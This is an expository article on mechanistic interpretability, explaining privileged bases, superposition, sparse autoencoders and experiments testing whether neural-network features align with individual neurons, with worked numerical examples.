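# Basis-aligned features in neural networks, and whether searching for subspaces avoids the choice of basis

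## Neurons, directions and subspaces in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have to work out what those numbers represent. This is easiest when each number in a layer tracks one property of the input, so that one rises when a text is in French and another when it mentions a dog. Some layers come close to this, but in others a single number rises for several unrelated properties, and each property affects many numbers.

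A vector can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, and how well properties line up with single numbers depends on which one is used. In some layers, the network's arithmetic singles out one coordinate system. Even in layers where it doesn't, properties line up with the stored numbers more often than expected by chance.

### Vectors, features and bases

A list of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions, with one axis for each number. The axes in which the network stores its activations form the neuron basis, and each axis is one neuron. A direction is an arrow of length 1 from the origin. The dot product measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The value of the first neuron is the activation vector's dot product with (1, 0, 0, …). Each neuron is therefore one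 of infinitely many directions, and geometry alone does not distinguish it from the others.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, require that a candidate feature's activation predict that the property is present, and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour to match. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of each feature's value times its direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Other features seem to need more than one dimension. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, cite findings that weekdays are arranged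 on a circle and numbers on a helix.

Not every direction should count as a feature. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, objects to definitions under which any function of the input qualifies, because a detector for "car and cat" would then count as a feature just as much as a detector for cars. If such mixtures were as good as the features they combine, every basis would describe the network equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons, which are coordinates that the architecture supplies, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables that the model uses.

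A basis is a set of n directions such that every vector in the space can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of them. In an orthonormal basis, the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A rotation, which here includes reflections, replaces one orthonormal basis with another. Its matrix Q is orthogonal, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity. A rotation changes the individual numbers in a vector but preserves every dot product, since (Qx)·(Qy) = x·y. Lengths, angles and distances therefore do not change.

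A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin. It consists of all sums of multiples of a few chosen directions. A feature subspace carries a single feature, and a method that looks for such subspaces describes each one with a group of directions, called a block.

### Two features in a plane

A layer with two neurons can represent feature A along (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along (−0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and they are perpendicular, because their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. When A has the value a and B has the value b, the activation vector is a(0.6, 0.8) + b(−0.8, 0.6). The first neuron's activation is therefore 0.6a − 0.8b, and the second's is 0.8a + 0.6b. Each neuron responds to both features, so one neuron's activation alone doesn't determine the value of either feature.

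If we turn the axes by about 53 degrees, one new axis runs along A and the other along B. The same vector's coordinates on the new axes are its dot products with A and B, which are a and b.

| Value of A | Value of B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Axis along A | Axis along B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Both neurons in the table are polysemantic, although the layer keeps the two features perfectly separate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with a 45-degree rotation. Two features start out on the neuron axes, and the rotation makes every neuron respond to both. Rotating back restores the original code, so mixed responses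 of this kind come from the choice of coordinate system.

Someone who looks for subspaces could skip the rotation and report the plane that contains A and B, which does not depend on coordinates. If the two neurons belong to a layer of a thousand, it is the same plane in the thousand-dimensional space whether one describes it by the two neuron axes, by A and B, or by any other perpendicular pair inside it. The matrix that projects vectors onto the plane is also the same, because AAᵀ + BBᵀ equals the corresponding sum for the two neuron axes.

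But identifying the plane does not identify A and B within it. The directions (0.99, 0.14) and (−0.14, 0.99) also span the plane, and each is an equal mixture of the two features, with opposite signs in one case and the same sign in the other. One can rotate the basis inside a subspace without changing the subspace or any point in it, which is called the within-block rotation freedom. This freedom is harmless if A and B are two coordinates of one feature, such as a position on a circle. If they represent a car and a cat, the plane combines two things that the network may use separately.

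### The residual stream and the MLP hidden layer

Language models today mostly use the transformer architecture, in which activations live in two rather different kinds of place. The residual stream is a running vector, one for each position in the text. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read the stream and add their results to it:

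stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention module, works in a much smaller subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Different heads can therefore write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

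Because the modules read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices so that the model's outputs stay the same. Under a rotation Q, every stream vector h becomes Qh, every matrix R that reads from the stream becomes RQᵀ, and every matrix W that writes to it becomes QW. Each reading is then RQᵀQh, which equals Rh, although every number in the stream has changed. (This argument ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each module, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring weights.) Elhage and colleagues concluded from this in 2021 that the residual stream has no special basis.

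The other place is the hidden layer inside the MLP. The MLP computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The hidden layer is the list of numbers that comes out of σ, typically four times as long as the stream vector. Here the trick with Q fails, because σ acts on each number separately. If feature B from the example arrives alone, as (−0.8, 0.6), ReLU turns it into (0, 0.6), which no longer points along B. On axes drawn along A and B the same input would be (0, 1), and ReLU would leave it untouched. The result depends on where the axes are, and the network, not the researcher, has put them there.

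### Privileged bases

The usual term for this difference is "privileged basis". The term already appears in the 2021 paper on transformer circuits, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains it using word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. Applying a random invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with entirely different basis dimensions. The embeddings therefore have a non-privileged basis, and there is no reason to expect a given dimension to differ from any other direction. A basis is privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the basis directions special, which may encourage features to align with them. Olah compares this to a processor whose operations act on bytes, which encourages programs to group information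 in bytes.

Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features will align with it, and that often they do not. A privileged basis is a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. A basis is privileged because of how the network treats its coordinates, but only measurement can show whether the features align with it. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction coincides with a single axis, and partially basis-aligned if every feature direction has only a few nonzero entries. A layer can have a privileged basis and meet neither definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also notes that a network with a privileged basis may represent features as combinations of neurons.

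The 2022 definition is based on architecture, and its examples class the residual stream as non-privileged. Later evidence makes that classification doubtful. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) found that the stream's coordinates are not arbitrary in practice, and provisionally attributed this to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. De Varda and colleagues found that the stored axes had a small but consistent advantage over random rotations in twelve language models. A privileged basis is therefore better understood as one that the architecture or the training process treats differently from its rotations. The same caveat applies to this wider definition, as de Varda and colleagues point out: a privileged axis can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to several features.

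### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than n features has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that the dot product with one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, with value t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU removes the two negative values. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. In 2022, Elhage and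 colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three, and at 90% sparsity they represented all five, with the directions arranged as a pentagon. No rotation can undo superposition, since rotations preserve the angles between feature directions. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give each feature its own.

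If superposition does occur, there are more feature directions than any basis has axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them by learning a longer list of directions, called a dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature values z = ReLU(Ex + c), usually with several times as many entries as x. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Dz + d, where each column of D is a dictionary direction and z gives the amount of each. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small over a large number of activation vectors. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The columns of D usually have to keep length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values in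 z and lengthening the columns, without making z sparser. A common variant, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, with k often between 32 and 150. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies the premise of this approach as the idea that accuracy and sparsity together will lead the SAE to the model's own feature directions. A good evaluation score does not establish that this has happened, since Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

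### Where the dependence on coordinates lies

Why do features align with a particular basis in some layers? And does searching for subspaces instead of single directions remove the arbitrary choice of basis?

Neither question has a clear answer until we separate two kinds of dependence on coordinates. The first is in the method. For example, a researcher might rank the neurons of a word embedding by how strongly they respond to a feature A, and find that the second neuron ranks above the first, with a response of 0.8 compared to 0.6. If the researcher then rotates the embedding and adjusts the following weights to compensate, the ranking can change even though the network computes the same function, because the ranking depends on the coordinates in which the embedding is stored. A rotation-equivariant method avoids this problem. Its answer rotates with the data, so it finds the same structure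 in any orthonormal coordinates. Methods that use only distances and dot products have this property.

In an MLP hidden layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the position of the neuron axes affects what the layer computes. A rotation-equivariant method that uses only the activations cannot take this into account, because it returns the same plane however the neuron axes are oriented relative to it. De Varda and colleagues raise a similar concern about the standard methods for comparing two models' representations, many of which ignore rotations by design and so miss any agreement specific to individual axes.

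Finding the plane of A and B with a subspace search doesn't determine the angle at which to draw two axes inside it. The way the values of A and B vary over many inputs, or the way the network later uses those values, might fix that angle.

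## Tests of whether features align with neurons

A common test for alignment compares a layer's neurons with the axes produced by a random rotation. Researchers record the layer's activation vectors for many inputs and score each neuron by how well it tracks some property. They then multiply the vectors by a random orthogonal matrix Q and score the new axes in the same way. The rotated vectors hold the same information, because multiplying by Qᵀ restores the originals. If neuron axes are no different from other directions, the two sets of scores should be about equal. If features lie along the neurons, the rotation mixes them and the scores fall.

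When a random rotation of the activations lowers a score, the meaning of the drop depends on the score. A score based on labelled concepts tests whether neurons match human categories better than random directions do. The accuracy of a retrained network shows whether the later layers can work with rotated activations, and similarity to a second network shows whether training leads to the same axes twice. Kurtosis can be measured without labels or a second network. In every version, a random rotation represents only a typical basis, so neurons that beat it may still fit the features less well than some untried basis.

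### Top images and labelled concepts

The early results conflicted. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examined the practice of interpreting a neuron by the images that activate it most. If φ(x) is the activation vector for image x and eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, these are the images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ. The researchers compared them with the images with the largest φ(x)·v, where v is a random direction. In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole carries the meaning. They judged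 the images by eye, without a numerical score, and noted that such an analysis doesn't explain how the layer behaves on other inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual inspection with a score over a whole dataset. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, so each of its units produces a map of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset, and marked the image regions above it. They compared these with the regions labelled as a given concept:

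IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

The areas of the intersection and the union are each summed over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio of these sums, the intersection over union, is above 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, only the one with the highest ratio counts. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

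Bau and colleagues counted the concepts detected by the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. After a random rotation, the axes detected 80% fewer concepts. Rotating the axes only part of the way caused a smaller loss, which grew with the size of the rotation. In a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

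The layer was about as useful after the rotation. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The next layer starts with a matrix multiplication, which can absorb Qᵀ just as the matrices around the residual stream can. A network can therefore lose most of its concept detectors and still classify images about as well.

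The two sets of results are compatible because a few top images show much less of a direction's behaviour than a score over the whole dataset does. Suppose that one neuron responds only to cars and another only to cats, that both range from 0 to 10, and that no image contains both a car and a cat. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then reaches at most 6 for a car and 8 for a cat. Every image above 6 shows a cat, so the direction looks like a cat detector. Above 3, however, it also picks up any car with an activation of more than 5. These cars lower the direction's IoU for cats, as do any cats it misses. Zhou and colleagues found real combinations of units like this, including one that seemed to detect heads. The top images for these combinations looked highly consistent, but their IoU was lower than that of the best single units.

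Random directions can therefore have coherent top images, as Szegedy and colleagues observed. But their broader conclusion that neurons are no better than other directions does not hold for the layers that Bau and colleagues measured. The 2017 result also has limits, because the threshold of 0.04 is lenient and the test misses units that track something outside the Broden vocabulary. The amount of alignment also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, than in one trained without it, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared to about 50.0%). They suggested that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training, but did not test this.

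### Rotating before the activation function

Zhou and colleagues rotated activations after the activation function. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the pre-activations, which are its inputs. In a network without activation functions, this would make no difference, because the next weight matrix could absorb the rotation. With an activation function σ, the next layer receives σ(Oa) instead of σ(a), where a is the vector of pre-activations and O is the rotation, and it may be unable to recover the information it uses.

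The 53-degree rotation from the two-feature example shows why. ReLU leaves the vectors (0, 1) and (0.42, 0.44) unchanged because they have no negative entries. Rotation turns them into (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.1, 0.6), and ReLU then maps both to (0, 0.6), so the later layers cannot distinguish them even after retraining. ReLU also discards information in the original network, but there the weights have adapted to what it discards.

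Brown and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's pre-activations at random, froze that layer and retrained all the others. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining did not restore the original accuracy, and accuracy fell further as they rotated more layers. The drop was similar to that from giving the same layers random weights and never training them. Rotating a single layer also raised the error, least in the first few layers and more deeper in the network. This is consistent with earlier evidence cited by Brown and colleagues that random features can replace the early layers of a vision network with little loss of performance.

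This experiment changes the network, whereas Bau and colleagues changed only the axes along which they read its activations, so it provides evidence that the network computes in a particular basis. The layer before the rotation has to stay frozen, because otherwise its weights W₁ could become OᵀW₁ and cancel the rotation before σ was applied. The loss of accuracy shows that the trained weights fit the axes on which the activation function acts, but it doesn't show that each neuron carries a feature people would recognise. Experiments that change the activation function can test its influence on alignment more directly.

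### Why CKA and CCA cannot detect alignment

A basis is convergent if separately trained networks learn matching neurons, regardless of the order in which they are numbered. A privileged basis need not be convergent. Two networks might both align their features with neurons but learn different features, or divide the same information into features differently.

The most popular measures of similarity between two networks' activations can't test whether features align with neurons, because rotating either network's activations doesn't change the score. Suppose that both networks process the same inputs, and that the matrix X has one row per input and one column per neuron of the first network. Y is the corresponding matrix for the second. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each neuron's average and then compares XXᵀ with YYᵀ. These matrices contain the dot products between the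 activation vectors of every pair of inputs, which a rotation preserves. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weights a and b that make the weighted sums of neurons Xa and Yb as highly correlated as possible. If a rotation Q turns X into XQ, the weights Qᵀa give the original sum, because XQQᵀa = Xa. Stretching and shearing don't change the CCA score either, since the weights can be adjusted to undo any invertible matrix.

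CKA and CCA give the same result whether the features align with neurons or lie at 53 degrees to them. A rotation test with either measure would therefore find no change, even if the features were aligned with neurons.

Khosla and Williams (2023) give a visual example in *Soft Matching Distance*, using the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet. Each filter belongs to one unit, and many of them detect edges. After a random rotation of the filters, hardly any look like edge detectors, but the two sets are equivalent under CKA and CCA. Researchers have defended this invariance by arguing that the next weight matrix can absorb any change of basis, but Khosla and Williams object that this reasoning leaves out activation functions.

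### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams wanted a measure that ignores the numbering of neurons but not a rotation of the axes. If both networks have the same number of neurons, one can pair each neuron in the first with one in the second, choose the pairing with the highest total correlation, and report the average. Their soft matching score extends this to networks of different sizes:

1. For each neuron, take its activations on the M inputs, subtract their average and scale the list to length 1. The dot product of two such lists, xᵢ·yⱼ, is the correlation between neuron i of the first network and neuron j of the second.
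2. Give each of the Nₓ neurons in the first network a weight of 1/Nₓ, and each of the Nᵧ neurons in the second a weight of 1/Nᵧ, so that both networks have a total weight of 1.
3. Assign the weight of the first network to the second, splitting a neuron's weight between several partners where necessary. Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from neuron i to neuron j.
4. Choose the assignment P that maximises the sum of Pᵢⱼ(xᵢ·yⱼ) over all pairs. This maximum is the score.

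If the first network has two neurons and the second has three, each neuron in the first is assigned a total weight of 1/2, which is distributed among the neurons in the second so that each receives a total of 1/3. The table shows the best assignment for one set of correlations.

| Pair | Correlation | Weight assigned | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and Y1 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.300 |
| X1 and Y2 | 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.133 |
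| X1 and Y3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 and Y1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 and Y2 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 0.033 |
| X2 and Y3 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.233 |

The score is 0.70. A simpler method would match each neuron in the first network with its best partner and average 0.9 and 0.7, for a score of 0.80. But that method doesn't require every neuron in the second network to have a partner, so a very wide layer tends to look similar to everything. The soft matching distance uses the same weights, but minimises the sum of Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² instead of maximising the correlations, and takes the square root. Unlike best-partner scores, this is a true distance because it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

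To test for convergence, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one of two networks and recalculated the score at each step. Both networks were ResNet20s, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. The match was best in the original neuron bases and worsened gradually as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, a different architecture, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100.

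The fall is also evidence that the bases are privileged. If training were equally likely to produce any rotation of a layer, a trained network and its randomly rotated copy would, on average, match a second network equally well.

### Privileged but only weakly convergent

Brown and colleagues also trained ResNet20 networks from different seeds and looked for the best one-to-one matching of neurons, but they reached a more negative conclusion about convergence. Earlier work had suggested that wide networks differ only in the order of their neurons, because averaging the weights of two networks reduces accuracy only slightly once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other. Brown and colleagues therefore made the network up to 32 times wider, but the correlation between matched neurons hardly changed with width and stayed far below 1. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower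 for two trained networks than for two untrained ones.

Another explanation for the success of averaging is that wide networks seem to tolerate another network's weights as a kind of noise. Brown and colleagues found that widening the networks also made averaging less harmful when they left the neurons in their original order, and when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Successful averaging is therefore little evidence that the neurons match.

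The two papers differ mainly in what they compare their measurements with. Khosla and Williams found that the match between two networks was better than the match after a random rotation. Brown and colleagues found that it was worse than both a perfect match and the match between untrained networks. Both findings can hold, because the neurons of two networks can be more alike than random directions are and still differ a great deal. The result for untrained networks is also a problem for the explanation that training produces the match. ReLU acts on the neuron axes even before training, so rotating one of two untrained networks might lower their soft matching score too. Comparing the drop in score before and after training would show how much of it comes from learning.

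When Brown and colleagues froze the first two blocks of a trained network and retrained the rest from a new random start, the later neurons matched those of the original network much more closely. This happened in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and in vision transformers. Both have residual connections, which might carry the basis of the shared layers forward. So independent networks fail to converge partly because they start from different points, and sharing early layers makes them converge more without changing the task.

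Khosla and Williams also used soft matching to look for shared axes between networks and brains. They compared four image classifiers with the brain activity of four people who had viewed 1,000 images in a functional MRI scanner. When they used linear regression to predict brain activity from a network's activations, the scores differed little between the networks or between three visual pathways in the brain. Soft matching gave higher scores for the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, than for the other two. Within the ventral pathway, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers. Regression can mix a network's neurons freely, so the differences that appeared only with soft matching must come from how individual units respond. But MRI measures small volumes of tissue that each contain very many neurons, so these results cannot show whether single neurons in the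 brain match single units in a network.

### Circuits of neurons in language models

A neuron can respond to a recognisable concept without affecting the output much. More recent studies of language models therefore look for circuits, small sets of components that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. If a circuit needs only a few neurons, the model's computation is sparse in the neuron basis.

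Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to this preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates, and set all the others to their average values. They calculated how much of the preference survived:

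faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average value. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 does as well as the whole model. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to this, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all the model's preference for the correct verb. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from SAE features were no sparser, so the SAE's larger dictionary offered no advantage over the neurons for this task.

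Arora and colleagues also looked for circuits in the MLP's output, the vector that it adds to the residual stream. These had to be about 100 times larger than circuits in the hidden layer. They attribute this to the activation function, which gives a privileged basis to the hidden layer but not to the output. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, because the two vectors also differ in length and come from different steps of the computation. Rotating the hidden activations at random and looking for a circuit on the new axes would be a cleaner test.

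Some neurons have roles that are easy to describe. Arora and colleagues asked the same model's chat version to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. They sorted 23 of these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, so these may not be typical of the other 234.

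Choosing the task in advance might also favour behaviours that use few neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for circuits without specifying any behaviour. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded which MLP neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together into communities. They then tested these communities on new prompts, using the KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, with 0 meaning no change. A community passed if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers caused a divergence of at most 0.2.

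One community, made up of one neuron in each of six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues also kept only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers: these six and four that are important for many kinds of prompt. The median divergence was then 0.053.

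This result would be hard to get if the relevant directions were unrelated to the neuron axes. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, and a random direction of length 1 has a typical component of only about 1/120 along each of them. Keeping one neuron per layer would then lose almost everything the prediction depends on. But removing any single member of the community left the prediction almost intact, and one pair of neurons could largely make up for the loss of the strongest. Several neurons carry overlapping parts of the same function, so the alignment is with a small group of axes rather than a single one.

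Searching for neurons directly and searching for subspaces can also identify many of the same neurons. Feucht and colleagues learned subspaces that control the model's arithmetic, then selected 28 addition neurons in layer 18 whose output weights aligned with them. To check their own method, Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by influence without using any subspaces. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 involved in sums with weekdays. Because Feucht and colleagues selected neurons for their alignment with the subspaces, the overlap doesn't show that the subspaces consist entirely of neuron axes.

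Communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared to 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3% when communities had to account for at least twelve layers at once. Many communities complete common phrases or suppress a particular word, and fewer carry out retrieval or calculation. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last position in each prompt and assigned each neuron to one community at a time, so they will have missed some circuits. The remaining prompts may depend on these missed circuits or on computations spread over many neurons.

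## How elementwise nonlinearities favour the neuron basis

An activation function such as ReLU is elementwise, meaning that it acts on each number in a vector separately. A weight matrix can absorb a rotation of its input, but ReLU generally can't, because rotating a vector before applying ReLU can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. The table shows this for x = (1, −1) and a 45-degree rotation.

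| Order of operations | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| ReLU, then rotation | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

No later matrix can correct for this on every input, because rotating before ReLU can also destroy information, as in the earlier 53-degree example.

### The transformations that pass through ReLU

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates an activation function does allow. For a function σ, they looked for every invertible matrix A that has an invertible partner B with σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x. The next weight matrix can then undo B, so the network's output stays the same. For ReLU, the matrices that qualify are permutations combined with positive scaling. In other words, one can renumber the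 neurons and multiply each by a positive number, but nothing else. Three kinds of input are enough to show this, with eᵢ as the axis of neuron i:

1. ReLU turns −eᵢ into 0, so ReLU(−Aeᵢ) must also be 0. Column i of A therefore has no negative entries.
2. ReLU leaves eᵢ unchanged, so ReLU(Aeᵢ) = Beᵢ. As column i of A has no negative entries, ReLU leaves it unchanged too, and B equals A.
3. ReLU turns eᵢ − eⱼ into eᵢ, so ReLU(Aeᵢ − Aeⱼ) must equal Aeᵢ. If columns i and j both had a positive entry in the same row, the left side would be too small in that row. Each row of A therefore has at most one nonzero entry, and because A is invertible, each row and column has exactly one.

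The only rotations that meet these conditions are permutations, which reorder the axes. The sigmoid, which maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, allows only permutation matrices. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero, allows the same matrices as ReLU unless the slope is exactly 1, in which case it leaves its input unchanged and allows every invertible matrix.

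Godfrey and colleagues proved that if every matrix allowed by ReLU maps a finite set of rays from the origin to itself, then each ray lies along the positive or negative direction of a neuron axis. These matrices are therefore enough to identify the neuron axes.

To test the theory, they trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, transformed the pre-activations of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. A random permutation with positive scaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. This comparison shows that the drop in accuracy doesn't come simply from disturbing a trained layer, which adds to Brown and colleagues' later rotation tests.

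The same transformations explain part of the difference between separately trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a permutation with positive scaling, which they optimised for accuracy. At all but one of the activation layers, the combined network's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the originals'. An unrestricted linear connection came even closer, so permutation and scaling do not explain the whole difference.

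Godfrey and colleagues also repeated Bau and colleagues' rotation test of concept detectors on three image classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the output of its residual blocks, and a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50, did not reduce it in the modified one, and increased it in the ConvNeXt.

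This is some of the most direct evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, because the two ResNets differ by design only in that function. But both networks without it also had far fewer units that detected any concept, in every basis. The number of these units might therefore not have dropped partly because there were so few to begin with.

### What makes alignment worthwhile

If the architecture, the initial weights and the training process all had full rotational symmetry, rotated copies of any trained network would be equally good and equally likely to result from training. Features would then line up with neurons only by coincidence. With an elementwise activation function, some orientations can work better than others, but symmetry alone doesn't determine which is best.

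If a ReLU layer's constants b₁ are large enough to keep every pre-activation positive, ReLU changes nothing, and the next matrix can undo any rotation. The layer is then linear, which defeats much of the purpose of an activation function. But this case shows that breaking the rotational symmetry allows features to align with neurons without forcing them to, so something else has to make the aligned solution preferable.

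One incentive to align features with neurons is to avoid interference, which ReLU can create even between perpendicular features. In the earlier example, when only feature B was present, ReLU turned it into (0, 0.6). The dot product with B is then 0.36 instead of 1, and with A it is 0.48 instead of 0, so the layer appears to contain more of A than of B. This interference doesn't occur if the features lie on the neuron axes and take only positive values.

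This pressure competes with the benefit of storing more features than there are neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the ReLU hidden layer of a toy model each represented a single feature when features were dense, and several as features became sparser.

### The energy cost of mixed neurons

A second incentive comes from two constraints on biological neurons, which cannot fire at a negative rate and use energy when they fire. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a simple linear model these constraints are enough to make each neuron respond to at most one feature.

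Suppose that A and B vary independently between −1 and 1. In the neuron basis of the earlier example, the first neuron's activation is 0.6a − 0.8b, which falls to −1.4 when a = −1 and b = 1. This neuron and the second, whose activation is 0.8a + 0.6b, each need an added constant of at least 1.4 to stay non-negative. A neuron that responds only to A or only to B needs a constant of at least 1.

The energy of a neuron is its average squared activation, which equals its variance plus the square of its constant. A rotation doesn't change the total variance, so any difference in total energy comes from the constants. They add 2 × 1.4² = 3.92 for the mixed neurons and 2 × 1² = 2 for the aligned ones. The mixed neurons need larger constants because A and B are independent, so the worst combination of their values eventually occurs.

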